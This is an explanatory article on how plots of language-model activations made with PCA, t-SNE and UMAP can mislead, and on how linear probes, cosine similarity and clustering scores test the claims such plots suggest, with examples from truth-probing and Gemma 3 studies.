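# Testing patterns seen in plots of neural network activations: linear probes, cosine similarity and clustering scores

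## What do plots of a model's activations show?

A neural network processes an input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The list for one input at one point in the computation is called an activation. Several thousand numbers are hard to interpret directly, so researchers who study the inside of language models often reduce each list to two numbers and plot it as a dot. When they plot a few hundred inputs, the dots often form a pattern. For example, true statements may fall on one side and false ones on the other, or each topic may form a separate cluster.

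Researchers were plotting activations before today's models existed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, cites an example from 1991. Jeffrey Elman applied principal component analysis, one of the three plotting methods described below, to the internal states of a small network and tracked how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

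### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The length of that list stays the same from layer to layer; in LLaMA-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, it is 4,096. Each layer computes two updates to every token's vector. The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on each position separately, transforms the result. Both updates add to the vector and neither replaces it. Barez and colleagues write the rule as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

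h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attn(h(ℓ−1)) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the vector after layer ℓ, and h′(ℓ) is the vector after that layer's attention update but before its MLP update. The running total is called the residual stream. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of online articles on how transformers work, gave an early account of it, in which every attention and MLP layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. The residual stream at layer 15 is therefore the token's starting vector plus everything the first 15 layers have added.

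To plot activations, a researcher must first choose a layer and a token position. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied how the LLaMA-2 models represent simple true and false statements, built on templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]." For the model with 13 billion parameters, they used the residual stream at layer 15, over the punctuation mark that ends the statement. They chose this location because, when they copied activations from a prompt with a true statement into a run on a false one, copies made around that position shifted the model's answer. Other layers in the broad middle of the network gave similar plots, but the token position mattered more. When they used the last word of the statement, the plots sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that all statements ending in "China", whether true or false, formed one clump.

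Once the address is fixed, each statement yields exactly one vector, and the numbers in it can serve as coordinates. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, 4,096 numbers locate a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, called the original activation space. One of Marks and Tegmark's datasets holds 354 negated translations, such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'", so it gives a cloud of 354 points. The space is impossible to picture, but the distance between two points is still the square root of the summed squared differences, with 4,096 terms in the sum. Any two- or three-dimensional picture of the cloud is a reduced plot.

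### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) makes a reduced plot by projecting the cloud onto a few straight axes. The researcher first centres the cloud by subtracting the average of all the vectors from each one. The first axis, called the first principal component, is the straight line through the centre along which the points vary most. *PCA-Plus*, a paper on the method's use in biology, gives the example of a cigar-shaped cloud, where the first axis runs along the length of the cigar. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. A point's coordinate on each axis is a weighted sum of its centred numbers, with the same weights for every point.

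In matrix terms, the directions are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix of the data, and the variance along each direction is its eigenvalue, λ. *Data Mining Methods for Omics and Knowledge of Crude Medicinal Plants* gives the standard formula for the share of variance that the first J of P components keep:

share = (λ₁ + … + λ_J) / (λ₁ + … + λ_P)

If a cloud of activations had variances of 6, 3 and 1 along its three components, a plot of the first two would keep 90% of the variance. It is good practice to report this percentage beside the plot.

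The share of variance that the first two components keep can vary a good deal within one model. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) reports that, for the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, this share rose from 59.5% at layer 0 to 94.3% at layer 12, then fell to 74.4% by layer 18 and 52.4% by layer 33. At layer 12, the first component alone accounted for 92.2% of the variance, and it tracked the lengths of the vectors almost perfectly. Scaling every vector to the same length reduced that component's share to 26.1%. The layer 12 plot, which kept the most variance of the four, therefore mostly showed how long the vectors were. A high share of variance means that a plot keeps most of the spread, but it doesn't show what the spread consists of.

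PCA also doesn't use labels. The researcher colours the dots afterwards, and whether the colours separate depends on what else varies in the data. Marks and Tegmark wrote their main datasets so that little besides truth would vary, and in the two larger LLaMA-2 models true and false statements separated on the first two components. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) reports much the same for LLaMA-3.1-8B on statements about cities, with the colours starting to separate around layer 8. On more varied statements, the same procedure showed no visible split at any layer. The proposed explanation is that wording and grammar determine the directions of greatest variance in longer sentences, which seems plausible because PCA chooses its axes by variance.

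### t-SNE and UMAP

A two-dimensional projection often puts points side by side that are far apart in the full space. *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (van der Maaten and Hinton, 2008) introduced t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding (t-SNE), which is designed mainly to keep near neighbours close together rather than to project points onto straight axes.

It starts by turning distances into probabilities. For a point i, the probability of "picking" another point j as its neighbour is

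p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

where x stands for the original vectors, ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two of them, and the sum in the denominator runs over every point k other than i. The numerator falls off steeply with distance, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that a point has three others at distances 1, 2 and 3, and that σᵢ is 1. The probabilities come to about 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. The nearest point takes nearly everything.

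The width σᵢ determines how far a point's neighbourhood reaches. The researcher chooses a perplexity, and the program finds the σᵢ that produces it for each point, so σᵢ is small where the cloud is dense and large where it is sparse. Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy (in bits) of the probabilities around a point. Van der Maaten and Hinton describe it as a smooth measure of the effective number of neighbours and give 5 to 50 as typical values for real data. In the small example, it is about 1.7. The program also averages p(j|i) with p(i|j) and divides by the number of points, giving each pair a single probability p(ij).

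For any arrangement of dots y₁, y₂ and so on in the plane, t-SNE computes a second set of pair probabilities q(ij), each proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²). This curve, a Student t-distribution, falls off much more slowly than the one used in the original space. t-SNE uses a slower curve because a plane has too little room to preserve all the original distances. For example, eleven points in ten dimensions can all be equally far from one another, which is impossible in a plane. With the slower curve, points that were moderately far apart may sit much further apart on the plot without penalty, and gaps can open between clumps.

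The program moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch between the two sets of probabilities, which it measures as the sum over all pairs of p(ij) · log(p(ij)/q(ij)). Van der Maaten and Hinton compare the process to springs that pull two dots together when they are too far apart and push them away when they are too close. Separating two true neighbours increases the mismatch a lot, while putting two points that are far apart in the original data side by side increases it only a little. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) note in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the procedure ends at a local minimum, an arrangement that no small move improves. A better arrangement may exist.

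UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) belongs to the same family. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced it, describes two phases, both with close counterparts in t-SNE. The first builds a network of links from each point to its k nearest neighbours, with stronger links for closer ones. The second lays the network out on a plane, where linked dots attract each other and other dots repel. The differences lie in the details:

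- UMAP measures each distance from the point's nearest neighbour outwards, so the nearest neighbour always gets the full link strength of 1, however far away it is.
- The link strengths do not have to add up to 1 over the whole dataset, which makes the method faster on large data.
- The penalty has an explicit second term for dots that sit close together on the plot without being neighbours in the original space.
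- In place of perplexity the researcher sets k and a minimum distance between dots. The paper calls the minimum distance an essentially aesthetic setting.

The axes of a UMAP or t-SNE plot have no meaning of their own, whereas each axis of a PCA plot is a direction in the original activation space.

### Four claims that people read from a plot

In *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) reviewed how scientists use such plots in 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. The text compared several clusters with one another in 46 papers, gave a meaning to the axes or to regions of the plot in 34, and related the layout to another variable, often shown by colour, in 29. They found that misreadings were common, above all treating the distance between two clusters on the page as a measure of how different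 they were.

Researchers who study language models do the same. Four claims come up often, and they are easy to confuse because one plot can suggest all four.

One claim a plot can suggest is that a boundary separates the points with one label from the points with another. For example, Marks and Tegmark's plots suggest that a boundary can separate true statements from false ones. In this kind of claim, the labels exist before the plot is made.

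A different claim is that the points form distinct groups, dense clumps with emptier space between them. This claim doesn't depend on how the points are labeled. Labels can be separated even when there is only one group, for example when an even, round cloud has all its true statements in the left half and all its false ones in the right. Points can also form groups that have nothing to do with truth. In the smallest LLaMA-2 model that Marks and Tegmark plotted, statements comparing two numbers clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty".

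People also use plots to conclude that two concepts are close or opposed, which is a claim about directions. Marks and Tegmark compared statements of the form "x is larger than y" with statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In each set, one can draw an arrow from the false statements to the true ones. The two arrows pointed in opposite directions in the plots for the 13-billion-parameter model and in the same direction in those for the 70-billion-parameter model. For statements about cities and their negations, the arrows in the 13-billion-parameter model were opposed in the early layers, roughly at right angles around layer 12 and aligned in later layers. True and false statements can be perfectly separated within each set in all of these cases, so separation alone does not determine the angle between the arrows.

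The last claim is that the points lie on a ring or along a path, so that their order matters. *UMAP* has a clear example, though it uses photographs instead of activations. It plots pictures of 20 objects, each turned through a full circle in 72 steps. The pictures of each object should form a loop, because the object returns to its starting position, and several of the plots show this. Elman's trajectories of a network processing a sentence are paths. Cashman and colleagues found another example of paths in a business paper that plotted French football clubs over ten seasons and inferred changes of strategy from each club's successive positions.

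### Three tests on the original vectors

Each of these claims is about the original activation space, so a researcher can check it there without a plot. Most of these checks use linear probes, cosine similarity or clustering scores.

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to predict a label from activations. With two labels, training chooses a flat boundary (a hyperplane) through the original activation space. The labels are linearly separable if some hyperplane has all the examples with one label on one side and all the examples with the other label on the other. Probes are usually scored by held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples not used in training.

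Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Whatever their lengths, it is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It can help test claims that two concepts are close or opposed.

The silhouette score helps test claims that activations form distinct groups. For each point, it compares the mean distance to the other points in its group with the mean distance to the points in the nearest other group. The score is the average of these comparisons over all points and ranges from −1 to 1. High values mean that the groups are far apart relative to their width.

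Linear probes, cosine similarity and clustering scores cannot show whether a row of points closes into a ring, so claims about rings and paths need separate tests.

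## Can a plot show groups that do not exist, or hide groups that do?

A plot can show false groups or hide real ones, and the plotting method determines which error is more likely. t-SNE can turn a tiny difference between two groups into a wide gap, and for some datasets it draws distinct groups as a single blob. PCA can't create a gap that is absent from the original activation space, because projecting points onto a few straight axes never moves two of them further apart. But it can easily hide a gap, or make a random sequence of points look like an orderly path.

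### One t-SNE plot for strong and weak groups

Bergam and colleagues showed that adding the same constant C to every squared distance leaves t-SNE's neighbour probabilities unchanged. The numerator of each probability, for two points at distance d, is exp(−d²/2σ²). Adding C multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−C/2σ²), so the factor cancels. The σ that matches the chosen perplexity also stays the same. Because the layout depends on the data only through these probabilities, the original and shifted datasets have the same possible t-SNE plots.

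A t-SNE plot can stay the same while the groups in the data become much less distinct. Suppose a dataset has two groups, with a squared distance of 1 between any two points in the same group and 4 between any two points in different groups. The distances are then 1 and 2, and the silhouette score, which is the difference between them divided by the larger one, is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Adding 100 to every squared distance does not change the t-SNE plot, but each point is now √101 ≈ 10.05 from the members of its own group and √104 ≈ 10.20 from the members of the other, so the silhouette score falls to about 0.015.

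One way to build the second dataset is to give each point its own extra axis and move the point √50 along it. Any two points then differ by √50 on each of two new axes, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to the squared distance between them.

Bergam and colleagues prove a general result for any dataset and any grouping of its points with a well-defined silhouette score. For any fraction ε between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots at every perplexity, but a silhouette score ε times as large. A plot with two perfectly tight islands, which would itself score 1, may therefore come from data that score 0.9, 0.1 or 0.001. They prove similar theorems for two other clustering scores, the Calinski–Harabasz index and the Dunn index, so the problem is not specific to the silhouette score.

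The groups in the weaker dataset are real. Adding a constant never changes which of two distances is larger, so every point in the example is still closer to its own group than to the other one. But the difference has shrunk from a factor of two to about 1.5%, and the plot doesn't show this. The theorem therefore shows that t-SNE can exaggerate existing groups without limit. That is still a problem for claims about the size of a difference, such as "the model represents these two kinds of input very differently".

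To try this on real measurements, they used gene-activity data from 2,638 single blood cells, with 50 numbers per cell. They shrank all the squared distances between cells, added 1 to each and computed new coordinates to fit. The t-SNE plot of this "impostor" dataset is almost indistinguishable from the plot of the real cells, but a chart of all the pairwise distances shows much fainter groups in the impostor than in the original.

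Many researchers run PCA first and then apply t-SNE to the shortened vectors. The constant then no longer cancels exactly, because PCA discards some of the dimensions that carry it. When Bergam and colleagues tried this on 1,000 points from two round clouds in 100 dimensions, they still found datasets with similar plots and very different silhouette scores. The constant does not cancel exactly in UMAP either. When they switched from the real cells to the impostor, the islands in the UMAP plot moved, but the overall picture stayed much the same.

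Independent noise in thousands of dimensions adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, so it largely cancels out in t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues drew points from two clouds in 250, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became more alike, but the plot still showed two groups. The plot is therefore useful for finding out whether any grouping lies beneath the noise, but misleading about how distinct the groups are.

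### When all the distances are nearly equal

The corners of an equilateral triangle are all equally far apart, and so are those of a regular tetrahedron. A regular simplex extends this to more corners, which require more dimensions. Its corners form no groups, and the silhouette score is 0 however one divides them.

Bergam and colleagues prove that every plot t-SNE can produce can come from a dataset arbitrarily close to a regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart. Their proof starts with the dataset behind any plot, shrinks its distances and adds a constant to them, which makes the distances nearly equal but leaves the plot unchanged. In a demonstration with 200 points, they kept all the squared distances within 1% of a common value and still obtained very different plots by making tiny changes chosen for that purpose. The theorem shows that such datasets exist but gives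 no estimate of how often they occur by chance.

This is more worrying for activations that spread evenly in all directions. In a perfectly round cloud with 4,096 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, two random points are about 90.5 apart, and that distance typically varies by only about 1, so the points nearly form a simplex. Real activations are often much less even. In the study of Gemma 3 discussed below, two directions held more than half of the variance at every layer plotted, so the distances between points are far from equal. Before making a plot, a researcher can check a dataset by computing the pairwise distances and seeing how much they differ.

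### One added point and the missing outliers

t-SNE can also hide groups. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two islands, as it should. Then they added a single point at the average of all the others, and the islands disappeared. The PCA plot of the same 401 points hardly changed.

This happens because, in a space with many dimensions, a point at the centre of the data is the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point. In a round cloud with 2,000 dimensions and a variance of 1 in each, a point's squared distance is about 2,000 to the centre but about 4,000 to another point. The central point therefore takes a large share of every other point's neighbour probability, which leaves less to hold the members of a group together. The effect is stronger at lower perplexities. Bergam and colleagues prove that at a perplexity of 1, the lowest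 possible setting, one added point can make a dataset with a silhouette score of at least 0.42 indistinguishable from one with no groups. Perplexity is normally set much higher, but their experiments at typical settings showed similar damage, including with 5,000 points. A single added point affected UMAP less, though several added points considerably changed the shapes of its clusters.

They found the same weakness in vectors from a language model. RoBERTa, an older text model, turned 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics into vectors of 1,024 numbers. Adding 220 specially placed points (roughly 10% of the dataset) could halve the silhouette score of the articles on the t-SNE plot. Adding 1,100 points far from the articles left the topics as clearly grouped as before.

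Distant points did little damage, which means that t-SNE conceals them. To measure how far out a point lies, Bergam and colleagues divide the width of the gap between it and all the other points by the largest distance among those others (or by 1, if that distance is smaller than 1). This ratio has no upper limit in the original data. They prove that it cannexceed about 3.3 in a t-SNE plot with many points, although their discussion of the theorem gives 3.6, and in their experiments it seldom passed 0.2. A point's neighbour probabilities must add up to 1 even if its nearest neighbour is extremely far away, so t-SNE always pulls the point towards the others. They also plotted 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent. PCA kept most of the fraudulent records apart from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them in.

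*Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2025) disagrees. It lists finding outliers among the tasks that suit both methods, partly because participants in a user study did it best with t-SNE and UMAP plots. Some of the disagreement is probably over what "outlier" means. Jeon and colleagues are thinking of an analyst deciding whether a point belongs to a visible cluster, for example to catch doubtful labels, while Bergam and colleagues mean points that are far from all the others. For those distant points, the theorem is hard to dispute, and a list of each activation's distance to its nearest neighbour is a safer guide than the plot.

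### What t-SNE does guarantee

Earlier theorems are more favorable to t-SNE. Bergam and colleagues cite proofs by Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) and by Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) that the standard procedure draws groups as separate clusters if they are compact and far enough apart in the original data. The 2018 proof covers groups with a wide range of shapes. If a model's activations did form a few tight, distant groups, a researcher could expect to see them on the plot.

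Those theorems show what plot to expect from given data, but a reader has to infer the data's structure from the plot. Tight clumps in the data produce islands in the plot, but barely separated data can produce them too, as the added constant shows. A lack of islands is also weak evidence that the data has no groups, because the guarantee applies only when groups are separated enough. Bergam and colleagues also describe work by Yang and colleagues (2021), who collected real datasets with clear groups that t-SNE failed to show even after reasonable tuning. These datasets did not meet the separation conditions in the 2018 proof.

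### What PCA hides

PCA is easier to reason about, because every coordinate on the plot is a weighted sum of the original activation values. If a straight line separates two colours on a PCA plot, a hyperplane separates the same points in the original activation space. Marks and Tegmark's plots are therefore sound evidence that the true and false statements they plotted are linearly separable. But a PCA plot leaves out the groups' spread in all the other directions, so the gap between them can look much wider relative to their size than it is.

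More often, a plot hides groups that do exist. Suppose that activations vary along two directions with a standard deviation of 10, and that along a third direction they form two equal groups whose centres are 6 apart, each with a standard deviation of 1. The variances along the three directions are 100, 100 and 10. A plot of the first two principal components keeps 200/210, or 95%, of the variance, but the two groups overlap completely in it, even though they hardly overlap along the third direction.

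Cashman and colleagues describe a case of this kind in chemistry, in which researchers used PCA on measurements of 42 turmeric samples and concluded that it could not clearly tell three species apart. A second method, which uses the species labels to choose its directions, did separate them. Such a method can find a separating direction by luck when samples are few, so this result does not settle whether the measurements distinguish the species, but it does show that the PCA plot's failure to separate them proved little.

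### Random walks that look purposeful

PCA can also mislead about paths. A random walk is a path in which each step goes in a random direction, regardless of the steps before it. On a map, such a path wanders and doubles back. But a simulated walk of a few hundred steps in 500 dimensions, plotted on its first two principal components, forms a smooth arch that moves steadily from one side to the other.

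The arch appears because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost at right angles. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine similarity between two of them is typically around 1/64, or 0.016. The steps therefore hardly ever cancel out, and the squared distance between two points on the walk is nearly proportional to the number of steps between them. When distances are that regular, the principal components are predictable. If t runs from 0 at the start of a long walk to 1 at the end, a point's coordinate on component k is approximately proportional to

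cos(kπt)

and the component's share of the variance is proportional to 1/k². The shares come to about 61%, 15% and 7% for the first three components. Since cos(2πt) = 2cos²(πt) − 1, a plot of the first two is a parabola. It keeps about 76% of the variance, a respectable figure to print beside a picture of a path that was going nowhere in particular.

A model's residual stream is a running total of its layers' updates, just as a random walk's position is a running total of its steps. Even if the updates were unrelated to one another and similar in size, a plot that follows one token through the layers would show one quantity that changes steadily from the first layer to the last and another that rises to a peak in the middle layers and then falls back. These curves alone therefore don't show that the model gradually builds up one kind of information while it uses another temporarily. Plots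 of a network's successive states during training can be misread in the same way.

Some arches may still reflect a meaningful process. Some researchers argue that when a process develops in stages, PCA tends to align its first component with progress through those stages. The turning point of the arch then marks the middle of the development, which may come well before or after the middle layer or the middle of training. This is a conjecture with some support from examples, so it needs checking in each case. The exact shape of the curve can also be informative, because walks with momentum or with steps of changing length give different curves. It is useful to compare the real path with simulated walks that have the same step lengths but random directions. If their plots look like the real one, the arch is not evidence of anything beyond accumulated steps.

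### A hidden boundary in Gemma 3

In *When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026), a PCA plot and a probe give different impressions of the same activations. Lee later retitled the paper *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language*, and the probe results below come from the first version. The study examined Gemma 3 4B, a small open Google model with 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each activation.

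Lee wrote five prompts for each of 17 philosophical puzzles, 85 in all: a standard statement of the puzzle, three rewordings and a similar statement that makes sense. For example, the sensible counterpart to "This sentence is false" was "The previous sentence is false". The model had to classify each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined (raising a real question without contradicting itself). It classified 47 of the 85 statements as expected. It called 58 of the 85 paradoxical, including 8 of the 17 sensible ones.

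Lee made PCA plots of the activations just before the model answered, at four layers. The layer 12 plot mostly showed how long the vectors were. The four labels did not form clean groups at any layer. Paradoxes bunched together in places, while contradictions and underdetermined statements were scattered among the others. Prompts the model classified correctly overlapped with those it got wrong.

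The activations contained more information about coherence than the plots showed. Lee trained a linear probe at each layer to separate the 17 coherent statements from the 68 others. Lee kept all five members of a family together when splitting the data, so the probe never had to classify a rewording of a statement it had seen in training. The probe was scored by balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the coherent statements and its accuracy on the rest. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5, whereas a probe that always answered "not coherent" would have an ordinary accuracy of 80%. Balanced accuracy was 0.50 before the first layer, 0.69 at layer 12, 0.79 at layer 18 and 0.76 at the last layer.

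Simple differences in wording did not explain this result. A classifier given only the prompt's token count scored 0.54, and classifiers given its words or letter sequences scored at most 0.52. Lee also shuffled the labels within families 1,999 times to estimate the probability of getting a score as high as the original by chance, which was 0.0175 after correcting for the 35 depths tested.

The plot and probe results are compatible because they bear on different claims. Lee coloured the plots by four labels, while the probe had to separate only two. PCA also chose its axes by variance, whereas the probe was trained to find a direction that separated the labels. At layer 18 the first two components left out about a quarter of the variance, and the probe's boundary may depend largely on that missing part. Even at layer 12, where the plot mostly showed vector length, the probe did better than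 chance.

Lee acknowledges that the probe might have picked up some difference in the wording of the two kinds of statement instead of coherence. Every coherent statement was the sensible counterpart in its family, and every other statement was a puzzle or a rewording of one. The study also covered only seventeen families. It is strong evidence that a probe can read a label from activations even when a PCA plot does not show it clearly, but weaker evidence that the label is coherence.

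### How often researchers misread plots

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis published since 2008 to find out how common these mistakes are. Seventy-five used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP, and 44% of the 136 papers gave no specific reason for their choice of method. They sorted the uses into seven tasks and judged t-SNE and UMAP suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers, but unsuitable for judging distances between points or clusters, the density of clusters, or how well labelled classes separate. Papers that attempted one of the unsuitable tasks often used t-SNE or UMAP anyway. t-SNE had the most cases of misuse, while UMAP had the highest rate. This misuse continued in papers published after two well-known guides to the methods appeared in 2016 and 2019.

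When people colour a plot of activations by "true" and "false", they are judging how well labelled classes separate. This is the most common use of such plots in research on language models, and t-SNE and UMAP are poor choices for it by the standard of Jeon and colleagues. They counted a paper as misusing a method if the method did not suit the task, without checking whether the paper's conclusions were wrong. Some of those conclusions may well have been right.

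They also interviewed 12 researchers who use these plots regularly. Several regarded t-SNE and UMAP as "immune to criticism" from reviewers. That would help explain why warnings have had so little effect, since an author who expects no objection has little reason to justify using these methods.

In the scientific papers that Cashman and colleagues reviewed, authors often used a plot as an improvised statistical test. In one paper, researchers used PCA to plot an electronic "tongue's" measurements of honey and took the visible separation of the dots as confirmation that the device could identify the flowers the honey came from. Other authors used a plot to suggest ideas and then tested them by other means, which is much safer. Still others checked that a plot separated some familiar categories and then relied on the same plot to explore new ones. However, a layout that separates healthy from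 diseased tissue may still distort whatever the authors look for next.

### A plot offered as confirmation of a probe

A similar improvised test appears in research on language models. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect hallucinations, answers in which a model states something false as if it were fact, and the probe scores well. The researcher then makes a t-SNE plot of the same activations, colours the correct answers blue and the hallucinations red, and presents the visible split as confirmation that the model represents the difference.

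The plot adds less evidence than it seems to, because it uses the same activations and labels as the probe, and any flaw in them affects both. If the hallucinated answers were longer, or if most of them concerned obscure people, then length or topic could separate the colours on the plot and also raise the probe's score. Plotting the same data cannot reveal this problem, so the researcher would need new examples in which the lengths and topics match.

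It is also hard to see which plot would have counted against the probe. If the colours had been mixed, the researcher could fairly have replied that t-SNE often hides directions that a probe can find, much as PCA did in Lee's study. A plot provides little support for a claim if no plot could have counted against it. The support is weaker still because changing the perplexity, layer, token position or random starting arrangement can alter the picture, and a paper usually prints only one.

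A split in the colours is some evidence about the activations, because t-SNE does not use the labels when it arranges the dots. If blue and red fall on different islands, activations with the same label probably tend to be near neighbours in the original space. A linear probe tests something different, which is whether a flat boundary separates the labels. Such a boundary can be perfect even when most points near it have neighbours with the other label. Labels can also form small, pure clusters arranged so that no flat boundary separates them. The researcher can easily test the neighbour pattern directly by finding each activation's ten nearest neighbours in the original space and counting how many share its label.

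## What does a successful linear probe prove?

A linear probe tests whether a flat boundary in the original activation space can separate inputs with one label from inputs with another. High accuracy on new examples shows that a weighted sum of an activation's numbers predicts the label or something correlated with it in that dataset. Further comparisons are needed to find out which. High accuracy does not show that the activations form separate groups, and perfect accuracy on the training examples alone can be meaningless.

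### How a probe works

Most probes are logistic regressions. Such a probe multiplies each of the d numbers in an activation by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant called the bias:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d·x_d + b

A positive score predicts one label, such as "true", and a negative score predicts the other. The points with a score of 0 form a hyperplane. The weights determine which way it faces, and the bias shifts it away from the origin. The probe converts the score into a probability by computing 1 / (1 + exp(−score)), so a score of 0 gives 50% and a score of 2 gives about 88%.

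Training is a search for good weights and a good bias. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, use a standard version that minimises

average of log(1 + exp(−y × score)) + (λ/2) × (w₁² + … + w_d²)

where y is +1 for examples with one label and −1 for examples with the other. The average runs over the training examples, and it falls as more scores have the right sign and lie far from 0. The second term is a penalty on large weights, a form of regularisation, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, training may never settle. If a hyperplane separates the training examples perfectly, doubling all the weights and the bias leaves the hyperplane in place but lowers the average, and doubling them again lowers it further. Gao and colleagues try 100 values of λ and keep the one with the highest accuracy on a validation set, a batch of examples reserved for choices of this kind.

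### Why perfect separation can mean nothing

Suppose a researcher labels each of the 354 negated translations in Marks and Tegmark's dataset by tossing a coin. The labels have nothing to do with the statements, but a hyperplane in a space of 4,096 dimensions can almost always separate heads from tails without error.

In 1965 Thomas Cover published a formula for how many labellings a hyperplane can separate. It assumes that n points in d dimensions are in general position, which means that no d + 1 of them lie on the same hyperplane. For hyperplanes with a bias term, the number of separable labellings is

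2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d)]

where C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n − 1. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that fail are those that give opposite corners the same label.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. A separable labelling of the existing points produces two new labellings if one of its separating hyperplanes can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Otherwise it produces only one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point removes one degree of freedom, so the number of labellings that produce two is the count for the same points in d − 1 dimensions. The count for n + 1 points in d dimensions is therefore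 the count for n points in d dimensions plus the count for n points in d − 1 dimensions. Repeating this step down to a single point gives the formula.

When n is at most d + 1, the formula gives 2ⁿ, which is every possible labelling. In 4,096 dimensions, any labelling of up to 4,097 points in general position is therefore separable. For larger sets, the separable share of labellings equals the probability of getting at most d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin (Papageorgiou, Nomula and colleagues, 2026, *Fundamental limits of distributed multiclass classification from simple binary decisions*). With 8,194 points, this is the probability of at most 4,096 heads in 8,193 tosses, which is exactly one half. The share falls steeply around this point, from about 98.5% at 8,000 points to less than 0.05% at 8,500.

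A clean split on a PCA plot is much better evidence than a clean split in the full space. By the same formula, a straight line can separate only 124,964 of the roughly 10¹⁰⁶ possible labellings of 354 points in a plane, while a hyperplane in 4,096 dimensions can separate all of them. PCA chooses the plane without using the labels, so a line that separates true from false there is very unlikely to be an accident.

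Gao and colleagues checked how often this happens with real activations. For each combination of six datasets and 28 layers, they searched for a hyperplane that made no errors on the training examples, and they found one in 152 of 168 cases. Some searches stopped before converging, and the researchers treat the count as a rough diagnostic. If anything, the count is probably too low, because a search that stops early can miss a hyperplane that exists.

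Perfect separation of the training points also doesn't determine the labels of new examples. In a 1964 technical report, *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, Cover calls a new point ambiguous if some hyperplanes that separate the training points put it on one side and some put it on the other. With 4,096 training points in 4,096 dimensions, every new point is ambiguous, because all labellings of the resulting 4,097 points are separable. With three training points per dimension, about half of new points are ambiguous if all separable labellings are equally likely. Cover notes that this calculation ignores any bunching of points by category. In real data, points with the same label often bunch together, and the penalty on large weights also favours some hyperplanes over others, so probes usually do much better on new examples than the calculation suggests.

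Rare labels are even easier to separate than Cover's count suggests, because the count covers all labellings, most of which split the points roughly in half. *High-Dimensional Brain in a High-Dimensional World* (Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin, 2020) reviews theorems about separating single points from the rest. For 2.7 million random points in a 100-dimensional ball, there is a more than 99% chance that every point can be separated from all the others by its own hyperplane. The paper also describes an experiment with a pedestrian-detection network trained on 489,000 images. A single linear unit picked out 25 randomly chosen false alarms without changing any of the network's correct answers on its training images. A researcher with 25 examples of a rare behaviour and thousands of ordinary examples should therefore expect a probe to separate them perfectly in training, whether or not the 25 have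 anything else in common.

Real activations may not be in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, note that Cover's assumption leaves out the low-dimensional structure of most real data, and they derive counts that include it. If all the activations lay exactly in a flat slice of 100 dimensions, the guarantee would cover 101 points instead of 4,097. But activations that are only close to such a slice still vary slightly in other directions, and a probe can use that variation if its weights are very large, which the penalty discourages but doesn't rule out.

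### Held-out accuracy and how it can mislead

Coin-toss labels are separable in training but unpredictable for new examples, so a probe trained on them would get about half of the held-out examples right. Held-out accuracy can therefore distinguish random labels from predictable ones when both are separable in training. In the study by Gao and colleagues, a dataset of statements about cities and a dataset of posts labelled for hate speech were each separable at 26 of the 28 layers. Across six models, the best layer's held-out accuracy was 98.8% to 99.9% for the cities, but only 74.1% to 79.0% for the hate speech.

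Held-out examples must also differ in substance from the training examples. If a dataset contains several paraphrases of each statement, a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set, and the probe can then do well by recognising near copies. Turns from the same conversation cause the same problem, because they share a topic and often a label. A grouped split avoids this by keeping all the paraphrases of a statement, or all the turns of a conversation, in the same set. Lee split the philosophical puzzles this way, keeping each family together.

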